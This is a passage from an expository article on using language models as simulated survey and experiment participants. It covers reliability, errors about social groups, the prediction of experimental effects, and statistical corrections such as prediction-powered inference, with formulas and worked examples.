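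The simulated answers were less reliable than people's here, with an average alpha of .54 to .55 for the 20 items, against .69 in people. The Lithuanian audit found that simulated answers were more reliable than people's. The way researchers draw the answers may explain part of this difference, since random sampling adds noise to every item, while a model that fills in a whole questionnaire in one go can keep its answers consistent. Neither study's simulated alpha is much of a guide to the quality of the questionnaire.

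### Errors about social groups

Wang and colleagues argue that when language models replace human participants, they both flatten groups, by making members too alike, and misportray them, by getting the group's typical view wrong. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė say in their summary that the problem is worst for people who belong to several identity groups, and that prompts naming a single attribute produce only a few generic characters.

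Averages over a whole population can hide these errors. Bisbee and colleagues studied simulated ratings of political feeling, such as how warmly people feel towards a party or a social group. According to the same summary, the average ratings matched those of people, but the effects of respondents' characteristics on the ratings did not. For example, if two equally large groups give a politician average ratings of 70 and 30 out of 100, and a model simulates their average ratings as 90 and 10, the overall average is 50 in both cases, but the simulated gap between the groups is twice the real one.

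The Lithuanian audit tested for such exaggeration by changing one detail of a profile and having the model answer again. Switching a person's role between manager and non-manager shifted the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Changing education shifted them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 in the human data, though only 15 people in the human sample had just a secondary education. Changing gender shifted them by 0.06, and the human data showed no reliable gender difference. On average, then, these models did not exaggerate group differences, a more encouraging result than those of Bisbee and Wang.

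The effect size here also depends on which standard deviation is used. For role, the paired Cohen's d was 1.07, more than twice the shift in human units. Flattening can also inflate an effect size. If a simulation reproduces the gap between two groups but halves the spread within them, the standardised difference doubles, and the groups appear to overlap far less than they do.

It is also hard to attribute a simulated difference between groups to the detail the researcher changed. Telling a model that someone is 65 may also change the health, income and retirement status that its answers reflect. Zhang and Ma call this unintended confounding. Researchers can measure and control for income in a survey, but they have no record of the income implicit in a model's answers.

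High agreement within a group can also be misleading. GPT-3's predicted votes matched the reports of 94% to 97% of Black participants in the original election study. Black Americans vote overwhelmingly for Democrats, so predicting a Democratic vote for all of them would have done about as well. The correlations, which depend on telling people within the group apart, were lower for Black participants (.71 to .87) than for white participants (.87 to .94).

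Silicon samples are most tempting when researchers want to study people who are hard to recruit, such as members of small minorities. Cummins argues that if no configuration works reliably for typical participants, one is even less likely to work for groups that appear less often in the training text. That is a reasonable expectation, though Cummins's data don't test it. Researchers who can't recruit members of a group are also unable to check whether the simulation represents that group accurately.

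### Making the choice of configuration visible

Cummins recommends preregistration, publicly recording the plan before seeing any results. For a silicon sample, the plan should name the purpose, the human benchmark and the criterion for success. Naming the criterion in advance matters because a configuration that fails at ranking people may still match the distribution of human answers, and a researcher who chooses the criterion afterwards can nearly always find one that the configuration meets.

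The next step is to run every reasonable configuration and report all the results. A specification curve plots them from lowest to highest and marks which choices produced each one. For Cummins's first study, it would show correlations ranging from −.40 to .78 instead of a single value. Their average happened to be close to the human figure, but one match is little reason to rely on the average elsewhere. Averaging the simulated answers themselves is worse. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the 37 models' answers for each person, the result scored below every individual model, because averaging removed most of the differences between people.

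If human data are available, researchers can use part of them to choose a configuration and the rest to test it. Cummins tried this with both studies. In half of the 85 people, the two scales correlated at .165, and the best configuration gave .169. In the other half, the human correlation was .357, and the same configuration gave −.02. With the 500 election-survey participants, the best configuration's correlation with the human associations fell only from .88 to .80.

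The first test failed at least partly because 42 people are too few. The human figure from a sample that small is noisy, and with so many configurations, one will nearly always match it by luck. A held-out half of that size is also too noisy to confirm a good configuration. To estimate a correlation of .26 to within .05, a researcher needs about 1,300 people. By then the researcher can answer the question from the human data alone, so the silicon sample is useful only if the same configuration also works for other questions.

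Cummins therefore suggests looking for a simpler method first. Hommel and Arslan, for instance, estimate the correlation between two scales from how similar their items are in meaning, without simulating any respondents.

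## Predicting the effects of psychology experiments

Most psychology experiments collect ratings only to compare them between conditions. The researcher randomly assigns people to two versions of a task, such as reading a vaccination message with or without a doctor's endorsement, and compares their average answers. A model that stands in for the participants has to predict the difference between the two averages correctly, but it doesn't have to get the averages themselves right.

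If the model's average is off by $b_0$ in the control condition and by $b_1$ in the treatment condition, its estimate of the true effect $\tau$ is

$$\hat{\tau} = \tau + (b_1 - b_0).$$

An error that is the same in both conditions cancels out when the conditions are compared. GPT-4o's empathy ratings were 0.386 points too high, but this would not change the difference between two stories if both ratings were too high by the same amount. But a model can rate one condition accurately and still miss the effect. In the rewording study of moral scenarios, changing "wrongfully convicted" to "rightfully convicted" lowered people's average rating by 3.95 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.05.

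### How a narrow spread inflates Cohen's d

Psychologists usually report an effect as Cohen's d, whose denominator here is the standard deviation within the conditions. Simulated answers tend to vary less than people's, which makes that denominator too small. In this made-up experiment, the treatment raises the average by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale for people and model alike:

| | Control | Treatment | Standard deviation | d | t with 100 per condition |
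|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.41 ($p = .16$) |
| Model | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 4.24 ($p < .001$) |

The model's raw difference of 0.3 points matches the human one, but its d is 0.60 instead of 0.20, and its result is highly significant while the human result isn't. Dividing the model's difference by the human standard deviation gives the correct d. Researchers can take that standard deviation from earlier studies that used the same scale with similar people.

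### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known evidence that models can predict effects is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues). It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond to the same materials, and the researchers computed each effect from its answers. The predicted and actual effects correlated at .85, making GPT-4 at least as accurate as human forecasters. The correlation was .90 for studies that were still unpublished, which couldn't have been in the training data, so memory of published results can't be the main explanation.

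*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of the effects in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated .89 with the effects, compared with .87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and .07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts.

The sizes were much less accurate than the ranking. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the 2026 *Nature* version of the 70-experiment study that GPT-4's effects were around twice as big as the real ones. A correlation is blind to this, but the cost is large. Let $f$ be the predicted effects and $b$ the multiplier that brings them closest to the real ones. Then

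$$\text{mean}(f-\tau)^2 = \text{mean}(\tau^2) - (2b-1)\,\text{mean}(f^2).$$

The first term on the right is the error from predicting zero for every experiment. If the best correction is to halve every prediction, $b$ is .5 and the second term is zero, so the uncorrected predictions are no better than predicting zero. If the predictions correlate .85 with the real effects, and the effects average out near zero, halving the predictions would remove about 72% of that error.

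Halving a model's predicted effects does not always make them more accurate. In a test of product changes described in Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, raw model predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect, so halving them would have increased the error. Too little variation in a model's ratings inflates d, but the raw difference between conditions can be too large or too small. The right multiplier has to be estimated from human experiments of the same kind.

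The .85 correlation is also across very different studies. Part of it may reflect differences in effect size between kinds of experiment, and predicting those differences doesn't help someone choose among five versions of one message.

### Effects that people didn't show

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI replace human subjects?*, had GPT-4 act as the participants in 154 published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the 618 main effects and 47.0% of the 138 interactions. A main effect is the average difference one manipulation makes. In an interaction, the size of that difference depends on something else, as when an apology calms strangers but not friends.

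Some of the gap between those two figures may be due to limitations of the human studies. With four equal groups, an estimated interaction has four times the variance of an estimated main effect, so published interactions often rest on weaker evidence.

Only 19.44% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were above the upper end of the original interval. If researchers measured the same effect in two human samples of equal size, the second sample's interval would contain the first sample's estimate about 83% of the time.

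The most troubling result is that GPT-4 showed a significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where people had shown none. Some of these may be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect, but that can't account for most of them. Even if GPT-4 detected every real effect and had a false positive rate of only 5%, missed effects would have to make up about 70% of the human null results to produce that figure. They would make up about a third if half the effects psychologists test were real and their studies had a 50% chance of detecting each one.

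The 2025 journal version covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The three models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions, and produced significant effects in 68% to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. They reproduced fewer results in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics, perhaps because developers train models to avoid biased answers, which is a problem when the experiment is about bias. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 picked the right outcome for field experiments about 78% of the time, but it also did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western countries.

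These experiments are becoming less useful as a test. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses 63 of them as training data, and if a model reproduces results it was trained on, that is weak evidence that it can predict new ones.

### A correlation of .89 with 52 false positives

Predictions can correlate well with real effects and still produce many false alarms. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas for experiments, of which ten would produce a real effect of $d = 0.5$ and 90 would produce none. For each idea, the model's simulated effect is twice the real one plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15.

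Across the 100 ideas, the simulated and real effects correlate at about .89. If the lab simulates 1,000 participants per condition and runs a t-test on each idea, all ten real effects are significant, but so are about 52 of the 90 nonexistent ones, so only 16% of the significant results are real. With 10,000 simulated participants per condition, there would be about 77 false positives, because the larger sample makes the test more sensitive to the model's errors without reducing them.

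The correlation is high because the ten real effects are much larger than the rest, and it barely changes if the model puts a nonexistent effect at 0.15 instead of 0. A significant t-test shows that the model's answers differ between the conditions, which can happen when people's don't. In this example the ten largest simulated effects would almost certainly be the ten real ones, so a lab could find them by ranking its ideas by simulated effect size, but not by counting significant p-values. Real effects vary in size, though, and small ones would be hard to distinguish from the model's errors.

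The published rates for GPT-4 make the same point more brutally. Treat 76.0% as its chance of showing an effect that exists and 71.6% as its chance of showing one that doesn't. If 10% of ideas are right, the probability that a significant simulated effect is real is

$$\frac{.10 \times .760}{.10 \times .760 + .90 \times .716} = .105.$$

A significant result in the simulation raises the chance that an idea is right from 10% to 10.5%. If half of the ideas were right, it would raise the chance from 50% to 51.5%. About half of the published social science findings retested in a replication project held up (Dolan, 2026, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*), and untested ideas probably do worse. The 71.6% figure somewhat overstates the false-alarm rate, for the reason given above, but the true rate would have to be far lower for significance in a simulation to be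 good evidence.

### Simulated groups

Zhu, Hu and colleagues extended such tests to group decisions in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026). The human data came from three tasks in foreign-policy experiments by Kertzer and colleagues. People chose between responses to an epidemic, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. They judged whether a military incident was deliberate, and the number of deaths varied. They also evaluated a proposal from either their own side or an adversary. Some people decided alone, while 3,213 decided in 771 groups, either as equals or with a leader who heard from advisers.

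The researchers created one GPT-4o agent for each group member, gave it a persona from the original survey, and let the agents talk in a shared chat before each gave a private final answer. For the group's decision, they used the median answer in groups of equals and the leader's answer in groups with a leader.

The simulated effect had the same sign as the human one in five of six group comparisons, and in four it also matched on whether the effect was significant. With only six comparisons, random guessing would match at least five signs 11% of the time. The clearest success was the epidemic task, where describing the choice in terms of lives lost made both people and agents take more risks. But this is one of the most famous problems in psychology, so it was surely in GPT-4o's training data.

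On the other two tasks, the agents' final answers within a group were more alike than people's, so a researcher using agents to study how much disagreement remains after a discussion would have underestimated it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could show who responds most strongly to a treatment, using participants who had decided alone. The human and GPT-4o results matched for 91 of 108 interactions between a treatment and a personal characteristic (84.3%), and none of those 91 was significant. Six interactions were significant only in people and eleven only in the simulation. Predicting no significant interaction every time would have matched the human results more often, in 102 cases (94%). However, six significant results in 108 tests is about what chance alone would produce, so there may have been no real interactions to detect.

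### Field trials and newer models

Survey experiments suit a language model because both the treatment and the outcome are text. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of predicting whether people got vaccinated against Covid-19 in two field trials. In Sweden, paying people 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the part of the sample held out for testing. Four open-weight models, fine-tuned on related trials and surveys, predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, predicted 4.2 points, but the trial was published before GPT-4o was trained, so its training data may have included the result.

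In Sweden, fine-tuning on a fifth of the trial's own data (the pilot sample) sharply reduced the typical error over five treatments, to between 2.3 and 3.0 points. That was still no better than predicting no effect for any treatment (2.3) and worse than simply using the pilot sample's estimates (1.7). The models had mostly learned the pilot sample's results, including its noise. In rural Ghana, where the pilot covered only ten or eleven villages per condition, the pilot estimate for the larger cash payment even had the wrong sign (−6.9 points, against 11.2 in the test sample).

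Batistoni and colleagues caution that eight noisy effects can't show whether a model has learned anything. Their results are a good reason to compare every model with a forecast of zero effect, but a weaker reason to give up on prediction, especially since all five models are well behind current ones.

Larger models and extra training have improved predictions in other studies. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that, across nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen failed to reproduce six results, while the 72-billion version reproduced seven. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on answers from 210 experiments and improved its predictions for studies outside its training data.

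The strongest recent results come from asking for the effect directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked how large each effect would be. No simulated participants were involved. Each model forecast only results that came out after its training cutoff. These are the mean squared errors, in squared standard deviations, for 862 effects from 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards:

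| Forecast | Error | Error without the trials' own sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | .0400 | .0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | .0348 | .0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | .0299 | .0245 |
| Claude Fable 5 | .0235 | .0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | .0213 | .0145 |

The last column covers the 538 effects with a known standard error. After removing the noise in the trials, GPT-6 Astra had 62% less error than the zero forecast. Its calibration slope was .86, where 1 means that the forecasts need no rescaling and .5 means they need halving. It had hardly any of the exaggeration seen in GPT-4's simulated answers. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it about that often for every model except GPT-5.1.

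Forecasting may work better than simulation, but nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same psychology experiments, and Vivalt's study used newer models in a different field. GPT-5 also came closer to the spread of people's moral ratings when asked to estimate it than when it answered as a participant, and a forecast in raw units avoids the problem of a compressed spread. Vivalt also found that studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast, so a vague plan may get a worse forecast.

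### Should researchers pilot their studies on a model?

Many researchers in this area propose using models to choose what to test, then testing it on people. Zhu and colleagues recommend simulation for picking treatments worth testing in a human group experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates exploratory uses from confirmatory research, which has to meet a higher standard.

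Even a mediocre ranking of candidate messages can reduce the number of participants an experiment needs. Suppose a lab has ten messages whose true effects average $d = 0.10$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting an effect of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 1,570 people per condition. If the model's predictions correlate only .4 with the true effects, the message it ranks first will have an expected effect of about 0.13, which takes about 920 people per condition to detect.

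Small human pilots also estimate effects imprecisely. With 20 people per condition, a pilot estimates d with a standard error of about 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's typical error in Vivalt's data was 0.12, about what a pilot with 138 people per condition would achieve. Always guessing zero was as accurate as a pilot with 52 people per condition. If psychology experiments turn out to be as predictable as economics trials, a model's forecast would estimate the size of an effect more accurately than most of the pilots psychologists run. According to Bickley, the *Nature* study found that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

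Testing a study on a model first can also expose mistakes in the procedure. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it on simulated participants. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew well and worked through 98 flagged problems, such as missing or conflicting details. They thought it was useful for prototyping but no substitute for human evidence. It won't reveal whether real participants get bored partway through, so a few human test runs are still worth their small cost.

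The proposal goes wrong when researchers use a simulated effect to choose their sample size. If GPT-4 predicts $d = 0.4$ and the true effect is 0.2, a study planned for 80% power will recruit about 100 people per condition and have a 29% chance of detecting the effect. The human study will probably find no significant effect, and the researcher may wrongly read that as evidence that the effect doesn't exist. Researchers can also try several prompts or models until one supports a favourite idea, and publishing the result as a "pilot" may make the idea look better tested than it is.

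I would worry most about the effects a model misses, because the lab drops the idea and nobody finds out. A false positive wastes one experiment, but that experiment reveals the mistake. The misses won't be spread evenly, since models have done worse on interactions and on topics like race and gender, and they may also do worse on ideas unlike anything in their training text. A lab that screens with a model should therefore also test a random few of the rejected designs on people. This gives up some of the savings, but otherwise the lab will only see how the model does on the designs that passed the screen.

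## Combining a small human sample with many model ratings

A lab with both human and model ratings can combine them in one analysis, where the human ratings correct the model's errors and the model's ratings make the estimate more precise. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. They contrast it with the more common practice of showing that a model agrees with people in some studies and then trusting it in related ones. Their main objection is that a model can agree very closely with people and still lead to the wrong answer to a research question.

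### How accurate ratings can give a wrong answer

Suppose a psychologist asks whether readers feel more empathy for women than for men who tell similar stories. Let $Z$ be 1 for a woman's story and 0 for a man's, and let $Y$ be the human rating. In the regression $Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Z + \eta$, the slope $\beta_1$ is the difference between the groups. If the psychologist uses model ratings $\hat{Y} = Y + \varepsilon$ instead, the slope becomes

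$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Z, \hat{Y})}{\text{Var}(Z)} = \beta_1 + \frac{\text{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

As in an experiment with two conditions, the bias in the estimated difference is the model's average error on women's stories minus its average error on men's. If the model rates women's stories 0.1 points too high and men's 0.1 too low, its errors average zero, and each is small on a seven-point scale. But if women's stories truly score 0.2 points higher, the model's ratings will show a difference of 0.4, or no difference if the errors are reversed.

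The same thing happens with labels. Suppose people find empathy in 50% of nurses' replies and 40% of doctors', and a model labels 90% of each group's replies correctly. If the model's errors are all misses for nurses and all false alarms for doctors, its labels show empathy in 40% of nurses' replies and 50% of doctors', which reverses the result. Even if it mislabels 10% of empathetic replies and 10% of unempathetic ones in both groups, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.

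Egami and colleagues simulated a study of this kind. Hullman and colleagues report that labels with 90% accuracy produced a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and that the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Coverage of 40% implies that the bias was about 2.2 times the standard error. A larger sample of texts would reduce coverage further, because it would shrink the standard error without changing the bias. With four times as many texts, fewer than 1% of the intervals would contain the true value.

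A reader of the blog post that accompanied the paper asked whether any of this applies when a psychologist has a model rate how much empathy a transcript shows. Jessica Hullman replied in *Validating language models as study participants* that it does, even if the model's labels predict the human ones very well.

### When could model ratings simply replace human ones?

Ludwig and colleagues worked out two conditions under which it is safe to simply substitute model ratings for human ones. The first is that the model hasn't trained on any of the scenarios the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, its accuracy on the tested scenarios may partly reflect having seen them in training and overstate its accuracy on the rest.

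The second condition is that the equations defining the quantity of interest still hold when model ratings replace human ones. For an average rating, the model's errors must average zero. For a difference between groups, the average error must be the same in both groups, and for a regression slope, the errors must be uncorrelated with the predictor.

Researchers can sometimes meet the first condition by using a model with public training data, or scenarios written after the model's training cutoff. Manning and Horton's method does not need this condition when the researcher can list every scenario of interest, such as all versions of a bargaining game with two to ten players and a few different budgets. They test the model on scenarios drawn at random from the list. Its accuracy on this sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the scenarios.

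The second condition is much harder to meet, because checking it takes human data on the question under study. Hullman and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they remark that researchers who could be confident of meeting it would no longer need the simulation. A random human sample can provide that confidence by showing that the errors are small and roughly unrelated to the predictor, but a researcher with such a sample might as well use it to correct the errors.

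### Deriving the prediction-powered estimate

The best-known correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have used equivalent estimators since the 1970s.

Suppose a researcher wants the average empathy rating of a large collection of stories. People and a model both rate $n$ of them, chosen at random, and the model alone rates $N$ more. Write $Y$ for the human rating of a story and $f$ for the model's. The average human rating is the model's average plus the average gap between the two:

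$$E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y - f].$$

The researcher can estimate the first term from the $N$ stories that only the model rated and the second from the $n$ stories with both ratings. With $\bar{f}_N$ and $\bar{f}_n$ for the model's averages on the two sets, the estimate is

$$\bar{f}_N + (\bar{Y} - \bar{f}_n) = \bar{Y} + (\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n).$$

The right-hand side shows why a biased model doesn't bias the estimate. If the model rates every story half a point too high, both of its averages rise by half a point and the difference between them stays the same. That difference shows whether the model scores the human-rated stories higher or lower than average, and the estimate adjusts for it.

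If the model's ratings are poor, though, the adjustment adds noise. When the model rates far more stories than people do, the unweighted estimate beats the human average alone only if $\rho > \sigma_f / 2\sigma_Y$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and model ratings and the $\sigma$s are their standard deviations. With equal spreads and a correlation of .25, its variance is 50% larger than if the researcher had ignored the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the adjustment by a tuning weight $\lambda$:

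$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n).$$

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimate. The variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\left(1 + \frac{n}{N}\right)\sigma_f^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight,

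$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\sigma_f^2},$$

and putting this weight back into the variance gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\frac{N}{n+N}\right).$$

The average of $n$ human ratings alone has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. The effective sample size, the number of human ratings that would give the same precision as the combined data, is therefore

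$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2 N/(n+N)}.$$

This formula depends only on the correlation and the numbers of ratings, not on the model's average error or spread. Compressed spread, which ruins a silicon sample, is harmless here because the weight rescales the ratings.

$N$ is the number of different stories, or of different people in a simulated survey, so asking the model about the same story 100 times doesn't increase it. The method can estimate averages, differences and regression slopes, but not the rating of a single item, such as a concreteness norm for "grasshopper".

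### An example with biased ratings

Suppose people rate 200 stories and their ratings average 3.30, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The model's ratings of the same stories average 3.80, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and correlate .6 with the human ratings. The model's ratings of another 2,000 stories average 3.70.

The covariance is $.6 \times 1.0 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, so the best weight is $0.48/(1.1 \times 0.64) = 0.68$. The estimate is

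$$3.30 + 0.68 \times (3.70 - 3.80) = 3.23.$$

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 model ratings alone | 3.70 | 3.66 to 3.74 |
| 200 human ratings alone | 3.30 | 3.16 to 3.44 |
| Both, with the tuning weight | 3.23 | 3.12 to 3.35 |

The interval from the model ratings alone is by far the narrowest and almost certainly wrong. The combined estimate is as precise as an estimate from 297 human ratings.

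The gain depends heavily on the correlation. The next table starts from 200 human ratings. Its last column shows how many people per group an experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d = 0.2$, if model predictions were unlimited.

| Correlation | Effective sample, 2,000 model ratings | Effective sample, unlimited model ratings | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
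| 0 | 200 | 200 | 393 |
| .25 | 212 | 213 | 368 |
| .5 | 259 | 267 | 295 |
| .9 | 759 | 1,053 | 75 |

GPT-4o's empathy ratings correlated .25 with those of individual readers, so adding them to a sample of 200 human ratings would be worth about as much as collecting 12 or 13 more. The digital twins that used people's earlier questionnaire answers reached correlations of .37 to .48 on single personality items. Correlations around .9 have mostly come from ratings averaged over many people, such as word norms. The method therefore helps least in studies where each participant gives one answer about their own attitudes or feelings, and participants for these studies are the most expensive to recruit.

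### Planning a study

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for how many human ratings a study needs. If model ratings are plentiful, the number falls by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between model and human ratings. A correlation of .5 therefore reduces it by about a quarter.

In an experiment, the relevant correlation is within each condition. A model that predicts a large difference between conditions will correlate with people's answers when the researcher pools the conditions, even if it can't predict who answers high or low within them. If the same items appear in two versions, the relevant correlation is between the human and model changes from one version to the other. Chen and colleagues note that this can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either version. For example, GPT-4o-mini's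 ratings correlated .99 with people's on the original moral scenarios, but hardly changed when rewording a few words shifted people's ratings by more than two points.

For labels, the gain also depends on how common the label is. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of the complaints that report harm and 90% of those that don't. If half of all complaints report harm, the model's labels correlate .8 with human ones and save 64% of the human labelling. If only 5% report harm, the correlation is .5 and the saving is 25%.

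*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that divides a budget between human answers and model predictions. In its example, a researcher has $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Spending everything on people buys 1,000 answers and gives a standard error of 0.0595. The recommended split is 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, with two predictions for each simulated participant (one per condition). This lowers the standard error to 0.0431, about the same as 1,900 people would give without predictions.

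The example uses made-up data in which the predictions correlate about .64 and .77 with people's answers, far above what studies have found for individual participants. With a correlation of .35 and one prediction per simulated participant, the best split is about 985 people and 7,500 predictions. This is as precise as a study of about 1,105 people, a 10% improvement on the all-human study.

### Ten thousand human decisions and 100,000 model predictions

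The largest demonstration on human behaviour is *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), which treats human answers as the gold standard and model predictions as potentially informative observations. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 model predictions to estimate how various factors influence such decisions. The effective sample size rose to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%.

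That gain corresponds to a correlation of about .35 under the formula for a mean. Unlimited predictions would have raised the effective sample only to about 11,420, so the 100,000 predictions had already achieved nearly all the gain possible with this model. A better model might achieve more. Krsteski and colleagues found a similar result with two large social surveys, starting from only 100 human answers and gaining up to 14%.

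Hullman and colleagues give three reasons for such modest gains. Models still predict individual behaviour poorly, and the statistical methods don't always use the data efficiently. People are also partly unpredictable. The same person may answer the same question differently on two occasions, which limits how well any model can predict the answers. If single answers have a reliability of .5, no predictor can be expected to correlate above .71 with them, so even a perfect model would at most double the effective sample size. Hullman therefore expects larger gains when a model labels text, because trained coders' labels usually vary less than survey respondents' answers.

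Predictions can also help without any simulated participants. Researchers who run randomised experiments have long adjusted for chance differences between the groups, such as one group being slightly older. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* does this with a model's prediction of each participant's outcome. In one setting, this 2026 paper reports a gain in precision comparable to increasing the sample by nearly 50%, which would require a correlation of about .58 between predictions and outcomes. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka also favour using predictions as supplementary measurements in a human experiment. They consider silicon sampling unreliable, although it sometimes comes close to human behaviour.

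### Two other corrections

Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, starts from the model's ratings of all items and subtracts their average error in the subsample that people also rated. If that subsample is a simple random sample, the result is the prediction-powered estimate with a weight of 1.

Its advantage is that the researcher can choose some texts for human rating more often than others, as long as the chances are known. If text $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of going to a human rater, and $R_i$ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise, the corrected rating is

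$$\tilde{Y}_i = f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - f_i).$$

$R_i/\pi_i$ averages 1 over the random selection, so the two $f_i$ terms cancel, leaving the human rating. A researcher studying rare reports of harm could therefore send half of the suspicious complaints to human coders, but only 2% of the others, and get an unbiased estimate for all the complaints.

Plug-in bias correction, from Ludwig and colleagues, uses the human subsample to estimate how the model's error varies across items, then subtracts the predicted error from each rating. If a model rates stories about bad events 0.6 points too high and stories about good events 0.1 points too high, the method subtracts 0.6 from ratings of the bad-event stories and 0.1 from ratings of the good-event stories. This can be more precise than a single average correction, but it depends on how well the researcher has described the errors. If the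 model also overrates long stories and the researcher didn't allow for length, a comparison of long and short stories will still be biased.

Wang and colleagues proposed a related method in 2020, which fits a line $Y = \alpha + \beta f$ to the items with both ratings and uses it to convert the model's other ratings. For an average, this is nearly the same as the tuned estimate. The fitted line passes through the two averages, so $\hat{\alpha} = \bar{Y} - \hat{\beta}\bar{f}_n$, and the converted average is

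$$\hat{\alpha} + \hat{\beta}\bar{f}_N = \bar{Y} + \hat{\beta}(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n).$$

The slope takes the place of the tuning weight. In the example with 200 stories, the slope is 0.75 and the weight is 0.68, but the two methods give estimates that differ by less than 0.01. A researcher estimating a simple average can choose whichever method is easiest to explain.

### What can go wrong

All of these corrections assume that the model makes the same kinds of errors on the items people rated as on the rest. Choosing the items for people to rate at random guarantees this on average. Suppose half of the stories are about bad events and half are about good events, and a model rates the bad ones 0.8 points too high and the good ones correctly. If people rate only the good ones, the model appears to need no correction, and the unweighted estimate for all the stories is 0.4 points too high, an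 error that its confidence interval doesn't reflect.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn that every method they tested, including using human data alone, is biased if whether a human rating is missing depends on what it would have been. A survey about loneliness has this problem if the loneliest people don't answer. Psychologists also often rely on students or online volunteers instead of random samples. Guerdan and colleagues have developed a method that reweights such a sample to resemble the target population. It remains valid as long as either the weights or the predictions of people's answers are right.

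A second assumption is that the model didn't learn from the human ratings used to correct it. If it did, its errors on those items will be smaller than on the others, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show with data on house prices that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers make this mistake when they fine-tune the model on the human subsample or, less obviously, when they try 252 configurations on the subsample and keep the one that agrees best with the human ratings. They should choose the prompt using one set of human ratings and estimate the correction using another.

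Very small human samples cause a different problem. The 2023 proposal for the tuning weight promised confidence intervals that always improve on those from human data alone, but that guarantee holds only for large samples. The researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few human ratings, and errors in the weight add noise. For normally distributed ratings and unlimited model ratings, the variance relative to human data alone is

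$$1 - \rho^2 + \frac{1 + \rho^2}{n - 1}.$$

This is below 1 only if $\rho > 1/\sqrt{n-2}$, the threshold that Mani and colleagues report. With 20 human ratings, the correlation has to exceed .24 for the model to help, and with 102 it has to exceed .10. The harm below the threshold is small (with 20 ratings, a correlation of .2 raises the variance by about 1.5%), but the usual confidence intervals are also too narrow.

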